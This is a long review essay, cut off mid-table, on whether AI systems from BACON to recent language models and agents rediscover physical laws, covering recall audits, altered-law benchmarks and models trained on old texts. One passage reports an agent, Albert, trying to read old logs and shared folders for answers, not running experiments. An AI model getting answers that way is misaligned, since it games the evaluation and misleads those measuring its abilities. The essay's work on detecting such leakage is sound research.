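Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) criticised BACON for skipping the stage at which a scientist makes sense of messy data. In a passage that Harkness quotes in *Salient Sentence Summary*, they argue that Kepler had many kinds of data, open to many interpretations, and that BACON's neat tables reflect "20-20 hindsight". On this view, people had already done the hard part by selecting only distance (D) and period (P) for the tables.

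Kepler worked on Brahe's observations for seventeen years before he found the third law, which BACON's rules reach in three steps. Heeffer describes Kepler's attempts to match the orbits to nested geometric solids and to musical intervals. Kepler thought of the third law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a calculation, and came back to it on 15 May. Nobody knows exactly how he got the idea, but Heeffer thinks he started from a proportion he hoped to find and checked it against the observations, which is roughly the reverse of BACON's method.

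Heeffer's other example, the bending of light in water, is a stronger objection to BACON. The law relates the sines of two angles, and BACON.4 received the sines instead of the angles. For centuries, astronomers relied on a table of angles by Ptolemy. His figures for light entering water fit (33i − i²)/4 exactly, where i is the incoming angle in tens of degrees, apparently because he adjusted his measurements to fit a regular pattern. A program looking for the simplest fit to the historical data could easily have found the wrong law.

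Simon had a partial answer to the 1992 critique before it appeared. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without telling them what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law, and a fifth came very close. They searched through possible formulas in ways that resembled BACON's rules. This is decent evidence that BACON's search is humanlike when the data are clean. But the participants received the same two columns as the program, so the experiment doesn't show how anyone would choose those columns.

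Langley and colleagues also thought they were modelling a fairly small part of science. Heeffer quotes their guess that inducing laws from data takes up 1% to 10% of a scientist's time. BACON did rediscover the formula that connects two chosen variables, and Chalmers and colleagues mostly objected to the idea that this was the main part of Kepler's discovery.

### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

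Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, aimed at the force law itself. They used 33 years of positions for the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and kept the last three years for testing. Their model was a graph network, a neural network that represents each body as a point and each possible interaction as a link. It calculated accelerations as follows:

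1. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small neural network takes the displacement between them and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector.
2. The model applies this vector to one body and its exact opposite to the other, as Newton's third law of motion requires.
3. It adds up the vectors on each body and divides by that body's adjustable number.

The last step is F = ma, a deliberate choice that makes the vector play the role of a force and the adjustable number the role of a mass. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), a forerunner, had noted that the parts of a graph network correspond to forces and their sum. Lemos and colleagues also randomly rotated the whole solar system during training, which encouraged the network to treat all directions alike.

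After training, they applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to 500 of the network's force predictions. The search program tried over 100 million formulas, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and favored those that gained a lot of accuracy for little extra complexity. The best-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravitation.

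The formula was better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted away from the true ones after several months. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network with the formula and relearned the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%, and the predicted orbits were as good as those from Newton's law with the correct masses. They expect the formula to work at any scale, but the network to work only on inputs like its training data. So the whole procedure recovered Newton's law, while the network had learned an approximation to it over a limited range.

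Lemos and colleagues say they could not have done this without building in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. The procedure still had to find how the size of the force depends on two masses and a distance, and the data could have favoured a different power of the distance. Newton too had his laws of motion when he derived the force. But the result supports only the claim that the procedure can find the law of gravitation when it already has the laws of motion.

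Also, astronomers who knew the law of gravitation had already removed most of the observational error from the data. Lemos and colleagues took the positions, at 30-minute intervals, from a NASA ephemeris, a table of positions that astronomers calculate by fitting a gravitational model to observations. This doesn't make the result circular, because the solar system does obey that model very closely.

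### Accurate orbits without the force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of planets, much as a language model predicts the next word. They built none of Newton's laws into the network. They trained it on ten million sequences, each describing a different simulated solar system with up to ten planets. The sequences contained 20 billion tokens in total, the units that such a model reads. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens.

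On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had stopped moving.

These scores can't show whether the model learned Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Continuing the ellipse therefore always gives the right prediction in this simulation.

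Vafa and colleagues therefore tested what the model does when it has to learn something new. Any learner that sees only a few examples must guess the rest, and its inductive bias is its tendency to guess in one way rather than another. A model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should find it natural to guess on the basis of masses, positions and velocities. The test is called an inductive bias probe, although it examines behaviour after further training and doesn't read the network's internal activity as other probes do. It works as follows:

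1. Choose a theory and specify its state, the information that determines everything the theory predicts. In Newtonian mechanics, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small, artificial tasks whose correct answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each, using random weighted sums of the quantities in the state.
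3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each task, which means training it a little further.
4. Have every copy predict the answers for the same set of new orbits.
5. Check whether orbits in similar states get similar predictions, and orbits in different states get different ones.

For two orbits i and j, the comparison uses

average over the copies of (prediction for i − prediction for j)²

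Vafa and colleagues compared the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly. The two sets of results didn't match, as they would have if the transformer generalised by Newtonian state. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

In a second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then tested it on other systems, each of which had contributed two labelled points to the training data. They ran symbolic regression on five samples of 1,000 predictions each and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, and another made it proportional to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the predictions came instead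 from an oracle that used the forces of the two most similar known states, symbolic regression produced Newton's law in all five samples.

The evidence that the network contains five different laws of gravity is weak. All five samples came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. If those predictions are poor, a search for short formulas may settle on a different bad formula each time by chance. The oracle shows that the search works on good predictions, but not how the search behaves on bad ones. Running the search on Newton's forces with random errors added would help settle this. The test does show that the model's force predictions don't follow Newton's law, even on cases chosen to resemble its examples.

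Vafa and colleagues trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and it did no better. The formula this time was m₁/eʳ. This result is evidence against one possible explanation for the first model's failure, that light planets orbiting a heavy sun reveal little about their own masses. Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models from 2025 a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in these models' training data.

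A model can score low on the inductive bias probe and still have learned something useful from training. Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to transformers trained on lists of Othello moves, where the state is the position on the board. The table compares a trained transformer with an untrained one. A score of 1 is perfect in every row.

| | Untrained | Trained on Othello |
| --- | --- | --- |
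| Same answer for move lists that lead to the same board | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different answers for different boards | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Accuracy after learning which colour has more pieces | 0.754 | 0.956 |

Training hardly changed the first measure and clearly lowered the second. But the trained transformer learned the new task, which depends only on the board, far more accurately. It must have learned a lot about the board that these two measures don't capture.

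The errors in Othello were also more orderly than the force formulas. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had some pieces wrong but still implied the correct set of legal moves. Models also tended to give similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. This suggests a rival rule of tracking just enough of the board to know which moves are legal next, which is all the original training required.

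### Three changes to the transformer

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the transformer had failed to learn Newton's law and suggested three changes to its design or training.

The first is spatial smoothness. Dividing a coordinate into 7,000 bins gives the network 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from examples that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues examined the model that Vafa and colleagues released and found that it had only partly learned this. A linear probe could recover a bin's position with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent distances accurately will have difficulty learning a law that depends on distance.

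In small experiments on a point moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that the probe's error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens, so doubling the number of bins made the error about 2.5 times as large. Using fewer bins helps, but the simplest fix is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

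Using ordinary numbers creates a problem that the second change, stability, addresses. When the network predicts a long stretch of an orbit, it uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors build up. Bins limit this buildup by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. With ordinary numbers, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training while still training the network to predict the correct next position. At the best noise level, the network with ordinary numbers beat the best network with bins for every amount of training data they tried. Vafa and colleagues had found bins better, probably because they had not used this kind of noise.

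Even so, these two changes did not produce Newton's law. The third change, temporal locality, was to limit how much of the past the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

in which a is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. The current and previous positions are enough, because together they determine the velocity. Liu and colleagues trained networks that saw only the last two positions and others that saw up to 100. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for quantities that describe the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes. The table gives the best R² in any part of the network.

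| Quantity | Two positions | 100 positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Force (strength and components) | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

At lengths in between, the force became steadily harder to read as the network saw more positions, and the ellipse became easier.

Noise probably explains much of this. The simulations use a time step of 0.2, and the noise level that worked best was 0.1. If each coordinate of a position is typically off by that much, a velocity calculated from two successive positions is typically off by about 0.7 in each direction, while a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 moves at a speed of 1. A network that sees 100 positions can average out the errors by fitting one ellipse to all of them. The networks with longer memories did predict the orbits more accurately, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to robustness to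 noise.

Every simulated sun had the same pull, so two positions and the time between them are in principle enough to work out the ellipse. A network that could remember only two positions could therefore have used Kepler's method, but the probe scores suggest that it mostly did something else.

They don't show that the network calculates a force and then uses it. Rearranging the equation above gives an acceleration of roughly (next − 2 × current + previous)/(Δt)². A linear probe could therefore read the components of the force from any activity that contains the two input positions and the predicted one, even if the network made the prediction another way. The strength of the force is better evidence, because a linear probe can't get it from the positions like this. An intervention would be better still. If the network uses the force, changing its activity in the direction that the probe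 associates with force should shift the predicted position by the amount that Newton's law requires.

The target was also simpler than Newton's full law. There was one fixed sun of constant strength, so the "force" depended only on the planet's position. The networks did not have to learn how force depends on mass, which the formulas in the earlier study got badly wrong. Liu and colleagues also did not run the inductive bias probe, so it is unclear whether force-like activity would help the networks learn new quantities from a few examples.

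### Removing obstacles or supplying the answer

| | What people supplied | What the system had to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BACON.1 | Two exact columns, with rules for ratios and products | Which powers of D and P to combine |
| Lemos and colleagues | F = ma, equal and opposite forces, symmetry | How force depends on masses and distance |
| Vafa and colleagues | Positions in bins | Everything else |
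| Liu and colleagues, short memory | Positions as numbers, noise, a memory of two positions | How the pull depends on position |

Giving a network ordinary coordinates instead of bins reveals that nearby places are close together, a fact no astronomer has ever had to discover. This would make any law about motion through space easier to learn, whether or not it resembled Newton's. Training with noise, which contains no physics, would do the same.

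Liu and colleagues describe the short memory as a minimal assumption that nature follows local rules. It is much weaker than building in F = ma, and it includes neither mass nor the inverse square. But they chose a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's equation needs exactly two. Someone who didn't know the law would usually choose the memory's length by keeping whichever network predicts best. Here, that would have meant choosing a long memory and getting Kepler's ellipses.

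A researcher might still prefer the short memory because it is simpler, or because the resulting network copes better with new situations. Liu and colleagues expect a force-based network to cope better, but this is speculation, since they did not test it on anything like a system with a second sun, where continuing an ellipse would fail.

Changing the law in the simulation while keeping the design fixed is one way to separate what the designers supplied from what the system learned. BACON would pass a simple version of this test, because its rules would lead to D²/P instead of D³/P² if the planets' periods equaled the squares of their distances. For the short-memory network, researchers could make gravity weaken with the cube of the distance and check whether probing then recovers an inverse-cube force. If it does, they could credit the network with learning how the force depends on distance,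 but not with discovering that two positions are enough.

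## Language models asked to recover published scientific laws

A language model's training data almost certainly contains many statements of Kepler's third law, whereas BACON had no physics texts to draw on. If the model receives the planets' distances and periods and answers that D³/P² is constant, it may have recognised the columns and recalled the law, worked the law out from the numbers as BACON did, or recalled the law's form and used the data to check it. For a famous law, each of these explanations makes the right answer nearly certain, so the answer does little to distinguish between them.

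Researchers use several controls to separate recall from inference. They ask the model for the formula before showing it any data, remove names that might prompt recall, or change the law so that the remembered formula is wrong.

### Asking for the formula before showing data

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, ran a recall audit on SciLaws-Bench, their collection of 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. They gave fourteen language models the quantity to predict and the names, units and typical ranges of the inputs, but no data. Each model made five attempts to write the standard formula. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of the five attempts had the same structure as the best published formula. The constants could differ, but the variables, exponents and number of terms had to match.

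Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all fourteen models, and 46 were recalled by none. Individual models recalled from 15% of the formulas (GPT-4o-mini) to 44% (Claude Opus 5.5). Huang and colleagues also ran the audit with ten OpenAI models on AI Feynman, an older collection of textbook physics equations. Recall averaged 59% there, compared with 28% on SciLaws-Bench, so a correct equation on the older test is much weaker evidence that a model inferred it rather than recalled it.

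A model that recalls a formula in the audit could have answered from memory, though it may still have used the data. It is riskier to conclude that a model that fails to recall a formula could not have answered from memory, because it might recognise the formula once the data suggest its shape. The audit also asked for the most commonly cited form, and a model that knew several might have given another. Huang and colleagues checked for this by accepting any published formula that fitted the data well, which raised the recall rate by only half a percentage point.

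### Fit and scientific validity

After the audit, the models received real data for the same problems and tried to beat the published formulas on data they had not seen. For most error measures, the score for fit is

fit = 1 − ½ × (error of the model's formula / error of the best published formula)

with a minimum of 0. A formula that ties with the best published one scores 0.5, and one with half its error scores 0.75.

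A separate validity score is the share of scientific requirements that the formula meets, such as never predicting a negative amount. It drops to 0 if the formula hides a lookup table or many extra constants. On a problem about gold nuclei capturing neutrons, Qwen3.7-Max had the best fit of any model, 0.73, but its validity score was 0, and its formula contained a resonance peak absent from the data. Across all problems, the better-fitting of two formulas was also more valid only 54% of the time, counting ties as half.

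The models beat the published formula on 12% of the problems where all of them had recalled it, and on 36% of the problems where none had. GPT-5.5, for example, recalled the standard formula for how gravity varies with latitude and exactly matched its performance. Knowing a formula may make a model less likely to search for a better one. But some formulas may also be famous because they are hard to improve on, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

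### Removing names and familiar symbols

Disguising a problem removes the cues that might prompt a language model to recall the published law. For example, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models values for the force on a planet without saying what the values represented.

Abhyankar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ACES*, used a disguise when they tested a method for finding the equations that govern how a system changes over time. They left out every physical description and called the variables x₀, x₁ and so on. The method repeats four steps:

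1. A language model proposes operations that the equations might contain, such as multiplication or a sine.
2. A symbolic regression program fits equations using those operations.
3. The method looks for a starting condition from which the fitted equations predict very different outcomes, and runs the real system from there.
4. The language model sees which operations worked well or badly and proposes new ones.

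The third step is an automated search for diagnostic cases. If two equations predict outcomes that are 10 units apart, at least one must be wrong by 5 units or more, whatever the actual outcome is.

The method recovered the correct form of up to 70.8% of the equations in one collection, compared with 20.1% for SINDy, a standard method that works from a fixed set of data. Good results are therefore possible without names, but measuring how much names help would require running the same systems with and without them. The language model also never writes the final equation, so it has little opportunity to recite one, but this also means that much of the success is due to the regression program and the choice of data.

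Even when the variables are renamed, a model that sees two quantities rise and fall in turn may recognise the textbook equations for predators and prey. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) is a test that can measure how much contextual cues help. It has four levels of prior information, which differ in how much the model is told about the physical context and the variables' names and descriptions.

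*AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) disguised research problems instead of equations. In an early version, presented at a workshop, Mishra and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's terminology. In the full study, a language model turned the abstracts of 1,214 machine-learning papers into problem statements that left out the solution, and then the same model or a different one proposed solutions. Over 70% of the proposals counted as successful, but fewer than 19% closely matched the published approach.

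Mishra and colleagues take this gap as a sign of problem-solving instead of recall. The gap is good evidence that the models were not reciting those particular papers, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. But a model could also combine methods it had read about elsewhere into a workable proposal. The large-scale success rate is based on written proposals judged by a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, which was also one of the solvers. In a smaller blind study, 20 researchers preferred the models' proposals to the published ones as solutions to the stated problem in 73.5% of the comparisons where they had a preference.

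### Changing the law

Changing the law is a stronger control, because a model that relies on memory will give a wrong answer. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) altered the operators or numbers in 12 laws of physics to make 108 new ones. For instance, gravity might weaken with distance to the power 1.5 instead of the square. The paper also adjusted the units of the law's constant so that the equation stayed dimensionally consistent.

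Each altered law appears in three settings, which makes 324 tasks. In the simplest, the agent experiments on the law directly. In the other two, the law is part of a larger system, and the agent has to isolate the law using other equations it is given. An answer is correct if it has the right mathematical form, whatever the values of its constants. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the eleven models.

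| Model | Law alone, slightly altered | Law alone, heavily altered | Complex system, heavily altered | All tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| o4-mini | 88.9 | 52.8 | 2.8 | 47.8 |
| GPT-5 | 90.3 | 87.5 | 40.3 | 75.9 |

GPT-5's accuracy hardly fell as isolated laws were moved further from their textbook versions, but it fell by more than half when a heavily altered law was placed inside a complex system. So the complexity of the system was a bigger obstacle for GPT-5 than the unfamiliarity of the law. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *DiscoverPhysics*, which tests models in simulated worlds with invented laws of motion. The best of eleven models passed only half the worlds and consistently failed those that required uncovering hidden structure.

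SciLaws-Bench includes altered laws meant to be scientifically plausible. For each problem, language-model agents proposed variants of a published formula, often by adding a term, and a judge chose one. Huang and colleagues fitted the chosen variant's constants to the real data and built a simulator with realistic noise for the models to query.

The score for recovered structure has five levels:

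| Score | What the model recovered |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing relevant |
| 0.25 | The relevant variables or the general trend |
| 0.5 | The published formula |
| 0.75 | The published formula and most of the added terms |
| 1 | The complete hidden law |

On average, the models scored at least 0.5 on 92% of the problems whose formula all of them had recalled, and on 61% of those whose formula none had recalled. They recovered the complete law on 12% to 13% of the problems in both groups. Recall therefore seems to help a model with the published part of a law but not with the new part.

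### The Beer–Lambert task

The Beer–Lambert law describes how much light a solution absorbs:

A = εcl

Here A is the absorbance, c the concentration, l the distance the light travels through the solution, and ε a constant for the substance. All fourteen models could write this law without seeing any data. In the altered version, all fourteen recovered the published form, but none recovered the complete hidden law.

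Recovering the published form is very weak evidence of inference here, since every model could have recalled it. It is less clear why they all missed the rest. They may have stopped looking once the familiar law fitted reasonably well, or the difference may have been too small to detect.

An invented example shows how this second explanation could work. Suppose the true law is A = εcl − k(cl)², where ε and l are both 1 and c runs from 0 to 1. The simulator's noise can be up to a third as large as the spread of the signal, which here is a typical error of about 0.1 per reading. A model with the smallest permitted budget can take 300 readings. If it spreads them evenly, it can estimate k with a standard error of about 0.05. If the true k were also 0.05, the extra term would lower the highest reading by 5%, but k would be no larger than its standard error. A careful scientist would then have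 no good reason to add the term.

The actual added terms may also be small, because Huang and colleagues fitted the hidden law to real measurements, which the ordinary law usually describes well. Running symbolic regression on the same readings would help show whether the missing terms could be recovered.

### Progress between models

Structural scores have risen quickly. The table compares them, as percentages averaged over all 118 problems, with the results of the recall audit.

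| Model | Formulas recalled without data | Structural score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 33.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 31% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58.7% |
| GPT-6 | 34% | 72.5% |

GPT-6 recalled about as many formulas as GPT-5.5 but scored 14 points higher, so a better memory for published formulas doesn't explain its lead. GPT-6 recovered the complete hidden law in 42% of all problems, and in 39% of the problems whose published formula no model had recalled. GPT-4o-mini never recovered a complete law.

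Some of these successes may still owe something to memory, because a plausible alteration may already exist in the literature. In one task, GPT-5.5 fully recovered a hidden law for how a crystal's refractive index n depends on the wavelength λ:

n² = A + B/(λ² − C) + Dλ²

Optics researchers already use formulas of this form for some crystals. The recall audit covered only the published formulas, so it would be useful to audit the hidden laws in the same way. NewtonBench's stranger laws are less likely to be recalled, but it is unclear whether anyone should expect such laws.

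### Does failure on an invented law show poor inference?

One objection to testing language models on altered laws is that it penalises them for knowing how the world works. A model that favours real laws has a reasonable prior for real physics, which will usually help its users. A physicist whose measurements contradicted the inverse-square law would also check the apparatus first, and would almost always be right to do so.

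Strong enough evidence should override a reasonable prior. If gravity weakens with distance to the power 1.5, doubling the distance divides the force by 2.83 instead of 4. In a simulator without noise, two measurements are enough to rule out the inverse-square law, however probable it seemed beforehand. In the invented Beer–Lambert example, the readings barely favour either law, so the model should prefer the familiar one. A researcher could calculate the likelihood ratio between the two laws on the data the model collected. A model that submits the familiar law when this ratio strongly favours the altered one has reasoned badly.

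*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by pairing each real law with an altered version in the same kind of noise-free simulator. Some of the laws are classical, and others come from papers published between April and September 2026. The table shows how often, on average, nine models found the exact formula after seeing four experiments they had not chosen.

| | Real law | Altered law |
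| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 classical laws | 58.6% | 0% |
| 24 recent laws | 21.3% | 8.9% |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar priors kept the models from accepting the altered laws. That probably explains part of the drop for classical laws. But if the models had not read the recent laws, memory would not favour the real versions, and the models still found those more than twice as often as the altered ones. The altered laws may be harder to find because the alterations can add nonlinear terms and interactions between inputs. Many formulas can also fit four measurements, and choosing between them requires some prior about what laws look like.

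Another part of the study suggests that the best model doesn't strongly favor familiar laws. Zhao and colleagues gave the models a formula combining the real and altered versions of the recent laws and let them run experiments to find out which version applied. GPT-6 Astra solved over 95% of both kinds of task after one experiment. It readily identified altered laws when it was given the candidates, so its main difficulty without them was coming up with the right form.

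GPT-6 Astra could often predict well without finding the law. On the altered recent laws, it found the exact formula in 9.7% of attempts after four preset experiments. After eight, its formulas predicted new results within the permitted error in 65.3% of attempts. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials. Such a formula can match the data without being the law, and it may fail badly beyond the range tested.

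Memory can't explain every failure to find a law, either. In one SciLaws-Bench task, GPT-5.5 had to find the hidden law behind a simulated rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. It fitted an exponential curve, which was the right form, but then submitted a quadratic and scored 0.25.

A model might also propose strange laws only because the task looks like a test. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) describes a useful control. One of its 15 simulated scenes follows ordinary physics, and each of the others changes one law. A model that reports a new law in the ordinary scene has overcorrected.

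### Re-deriving research findings

An agent's conclusion from an experiment can also come from memory. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions from 30 published studies of language models but withheld the studies' methods and results. The agents had to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions. One question was how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in a long text. Models did best in the published study when it was at the beginning or end.

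Wang and colleagues broke each conclusion into separate claims and compared them with the published findings. The F₁ score combines precision (P), the share of the agent's claims that were correct, with recall (R), the share of published claims that it found:

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7 out of 100. These tests mostly date from August 2025, so they don't show what current agents can do. The agents did particularly badly when a study depended on a careful control. To test for racial bias in medical predictions, the original researchers removed every sign of race from patients' notes, then added a single race label. All four agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues to race.

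Wang and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing studies published before and after the end of each model's training data, within each difficulty level. The table gives average F₁ scores for one agent program, OpenHands, with the number of studies in brackets.

| Model and difficulty | Published before | Published after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini, easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini, medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
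| o4-mini, hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5, easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5, medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5, hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

If the models had memorised findings, they should score higher on older studies, but the differences between older and newer studies go in both directions. Wang and colleagues conclude only that there is no strong sign of contamination. The groups are too small to rule out a moderate effect, and GPT-5 scored almost twice as high on older medium studies as on newer ones.

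They also argue that the agents had to write code and interpret its output, which limits the value of remembering a paper. This is only partly convincing, because the score depends on the final conclusion, and an agent could report a remembered finding regardless of what its experiment produced. A recall audit in which the same agents answer the research questions without running anything would help here too.

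### Answers left in the test environment

An invented law protects against leakage from training data, but an agent can still find the answer in files it can access. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built an agent called Albert and placed it in five virtual worlds with invented rules. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that in early runs Albert could sometimes see old logs or shared folders, and that it sometimes tried to inspect previous attempts instead of experimenting.

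A correct answer that an agent gets by reading old logs doesn't show that it can discover a law from experiments. Reading them is still sensible when the task is to find the rules, and a human scientist would read earlier lab notes too. A recall audit would not detect the problem, because the model has no memory of the rules before the run starts. In response, ARIA isolated the runs from one another and restricted the agent's memory.

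Other tests differ in how they guard against agents looking up the answer. SciLaws-Bench blocks the agent's code from reading files or using the network. The FIRE-Bench agents might have been able to find the original papers online, and Wang and colleagues relied on inspecting the run records, where they saw no attempts to do so.

ARIA also keeps the rules of its worlds secret so that later models aren't trained on them. Zheng and colleagues published NewtonBench's code and data, so others can check the test, but newer models may have been trained on the altered laws. A high score from a 2026 model on NewtonBench would therefore need a separate check for whether the model had recalled those laws.

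## Models trained on old texts, and matches with unpublished research

Asking a model for a formula before showing it data can reveal that it knows the formula, but can't prove that it has never seen it. A more direct control is to train a model only on text written before the discovery. Hassabis proposed the best-known version at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, the test is to train a system on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would count a system that succeeded as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

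General relativity is a much better target than a Go proverb, because its equations are exact:

R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the matter and energy that cause it, and κ is a constant. A physicist could check whether a model's equations give the same predictions.

A complete library with a 1911 cutoff would already contain the starting point of general relativity, the equivalence principle, which says that acceleration mimics gravity. According to *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), Einstein realised this in 1907 while writing a review of relativity, and he published the idea in that review. A model trained on the library would still have to find the mathematics of curvature, which Einstein took up in 1912, but testing whether it could come up with the principle itself would require a cutoff before 1907.

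Five researchers set out a fuller protocol in May 2026, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. An expert committee picks a historical breakthrough and assembles the knowledge that existed before it.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve, without pointing to the clues that later proved crucial.
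4. The system may ask for experimental results, and the experts supply any that scientists of the period could have obtained.
5. The testers compare the system's answer with the historical one. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent or better.

Fixing the design before anyone picks the breakthrough makes it harder for researchers to build part of the answer into it, as they did when they gave a planetary network a memory of exactly two positions. However, each breakthrough may then need a newly trained model. The protocol does not specify how long a system may take or how many breakthroughs it must reproduce.

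*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends testing AI with such reconstructions and with artificial worlds that have hidden laws. It argues that if AI passed both kinds of test but produced no comparable new physics, the remaining theories might be too complex or too hard to test. The tests might also have been easier than real discovery, because someone had already chosen a problem with a known solution.

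### A model that stops at 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something close to Hassabis's test. Hla trained a language model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. According to 科技日报's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), Hla described to the model phenomena that physicists could observe at the time, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator.

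The model mostly failed and tended to imitate the language of old texts. But one output described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which resembles Einstein's 1905 proposal that light comes in quanta.

The resemblance is weak evidence of rediscovery. Newton had argued that light consists of particles, and books from before 1900 discuss that theory at length, so a model could talk about separate pieces of light without any new idea. Einstein's proposal was more specific. Each quantum has energy hν, where ν is the light's frequency and h is a constant, so the fastest electrons leave the metal with energy

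K = hν − W

in which W is the energy an electron needs to escape. Brighter light of the same colour should release more electrons but not faster ones, while light of a higher frequency should release faster ones. Asking the model to predict both changes would distinguish Einstein's rule from a general statement about pulses.

The failures don't show much either. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) lists Hla's model as GPT-1900, with 3.29 billion parameters. It scored 36.7% on a set of easy school science questions, compared with 77.4% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size. A model that struggles with school science would probably not derive relativity even if the method worked.

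### How later knowledge gets into old texts

It is hard to keep later information out of a model trained on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes such models as "contamination-free by construction". It presents talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text dated before 1931. Talkie can nevertheless give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version could name the US president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed.

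Modern text can get into the training data when a library catalogue gives the wrong year for a modern book, or when an old book has a later introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents containing anachronistic phrases, but some got through.

The software that turns scanned pages into text can also add modern knowledge. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription systems, which use AI models trained on modern data, sometimes inserted modern facts. Older systems avoid this but make so many errors that a model trained on their output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised that efficiency to about 70%.

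Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, but the model still contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced both leaks to periodicals. The catalogue listed each periodical under the year it began, so volumes printed decades later passed the date filter.

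Modern knowledge can also leak in after the main training, when developers teach the model to answer questions. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, then trained Talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. After this process, one version produced bulleted lists. Hla's model was trained on answers that modern language models had written freely. Such answers can pass on a preference for modern explanations even if they never mention relativity.

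Luo and colleagues used a stricter method. Every answer in their training examples had to come from a passage printed before 1914, and could contain only words from that passage or from a short list of common words such as "the". Claude Opus still wrote some of the questions, and people then checked them.

To look for leaks, they asked several models about historical events. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question, whether or not it gave the right year.

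| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
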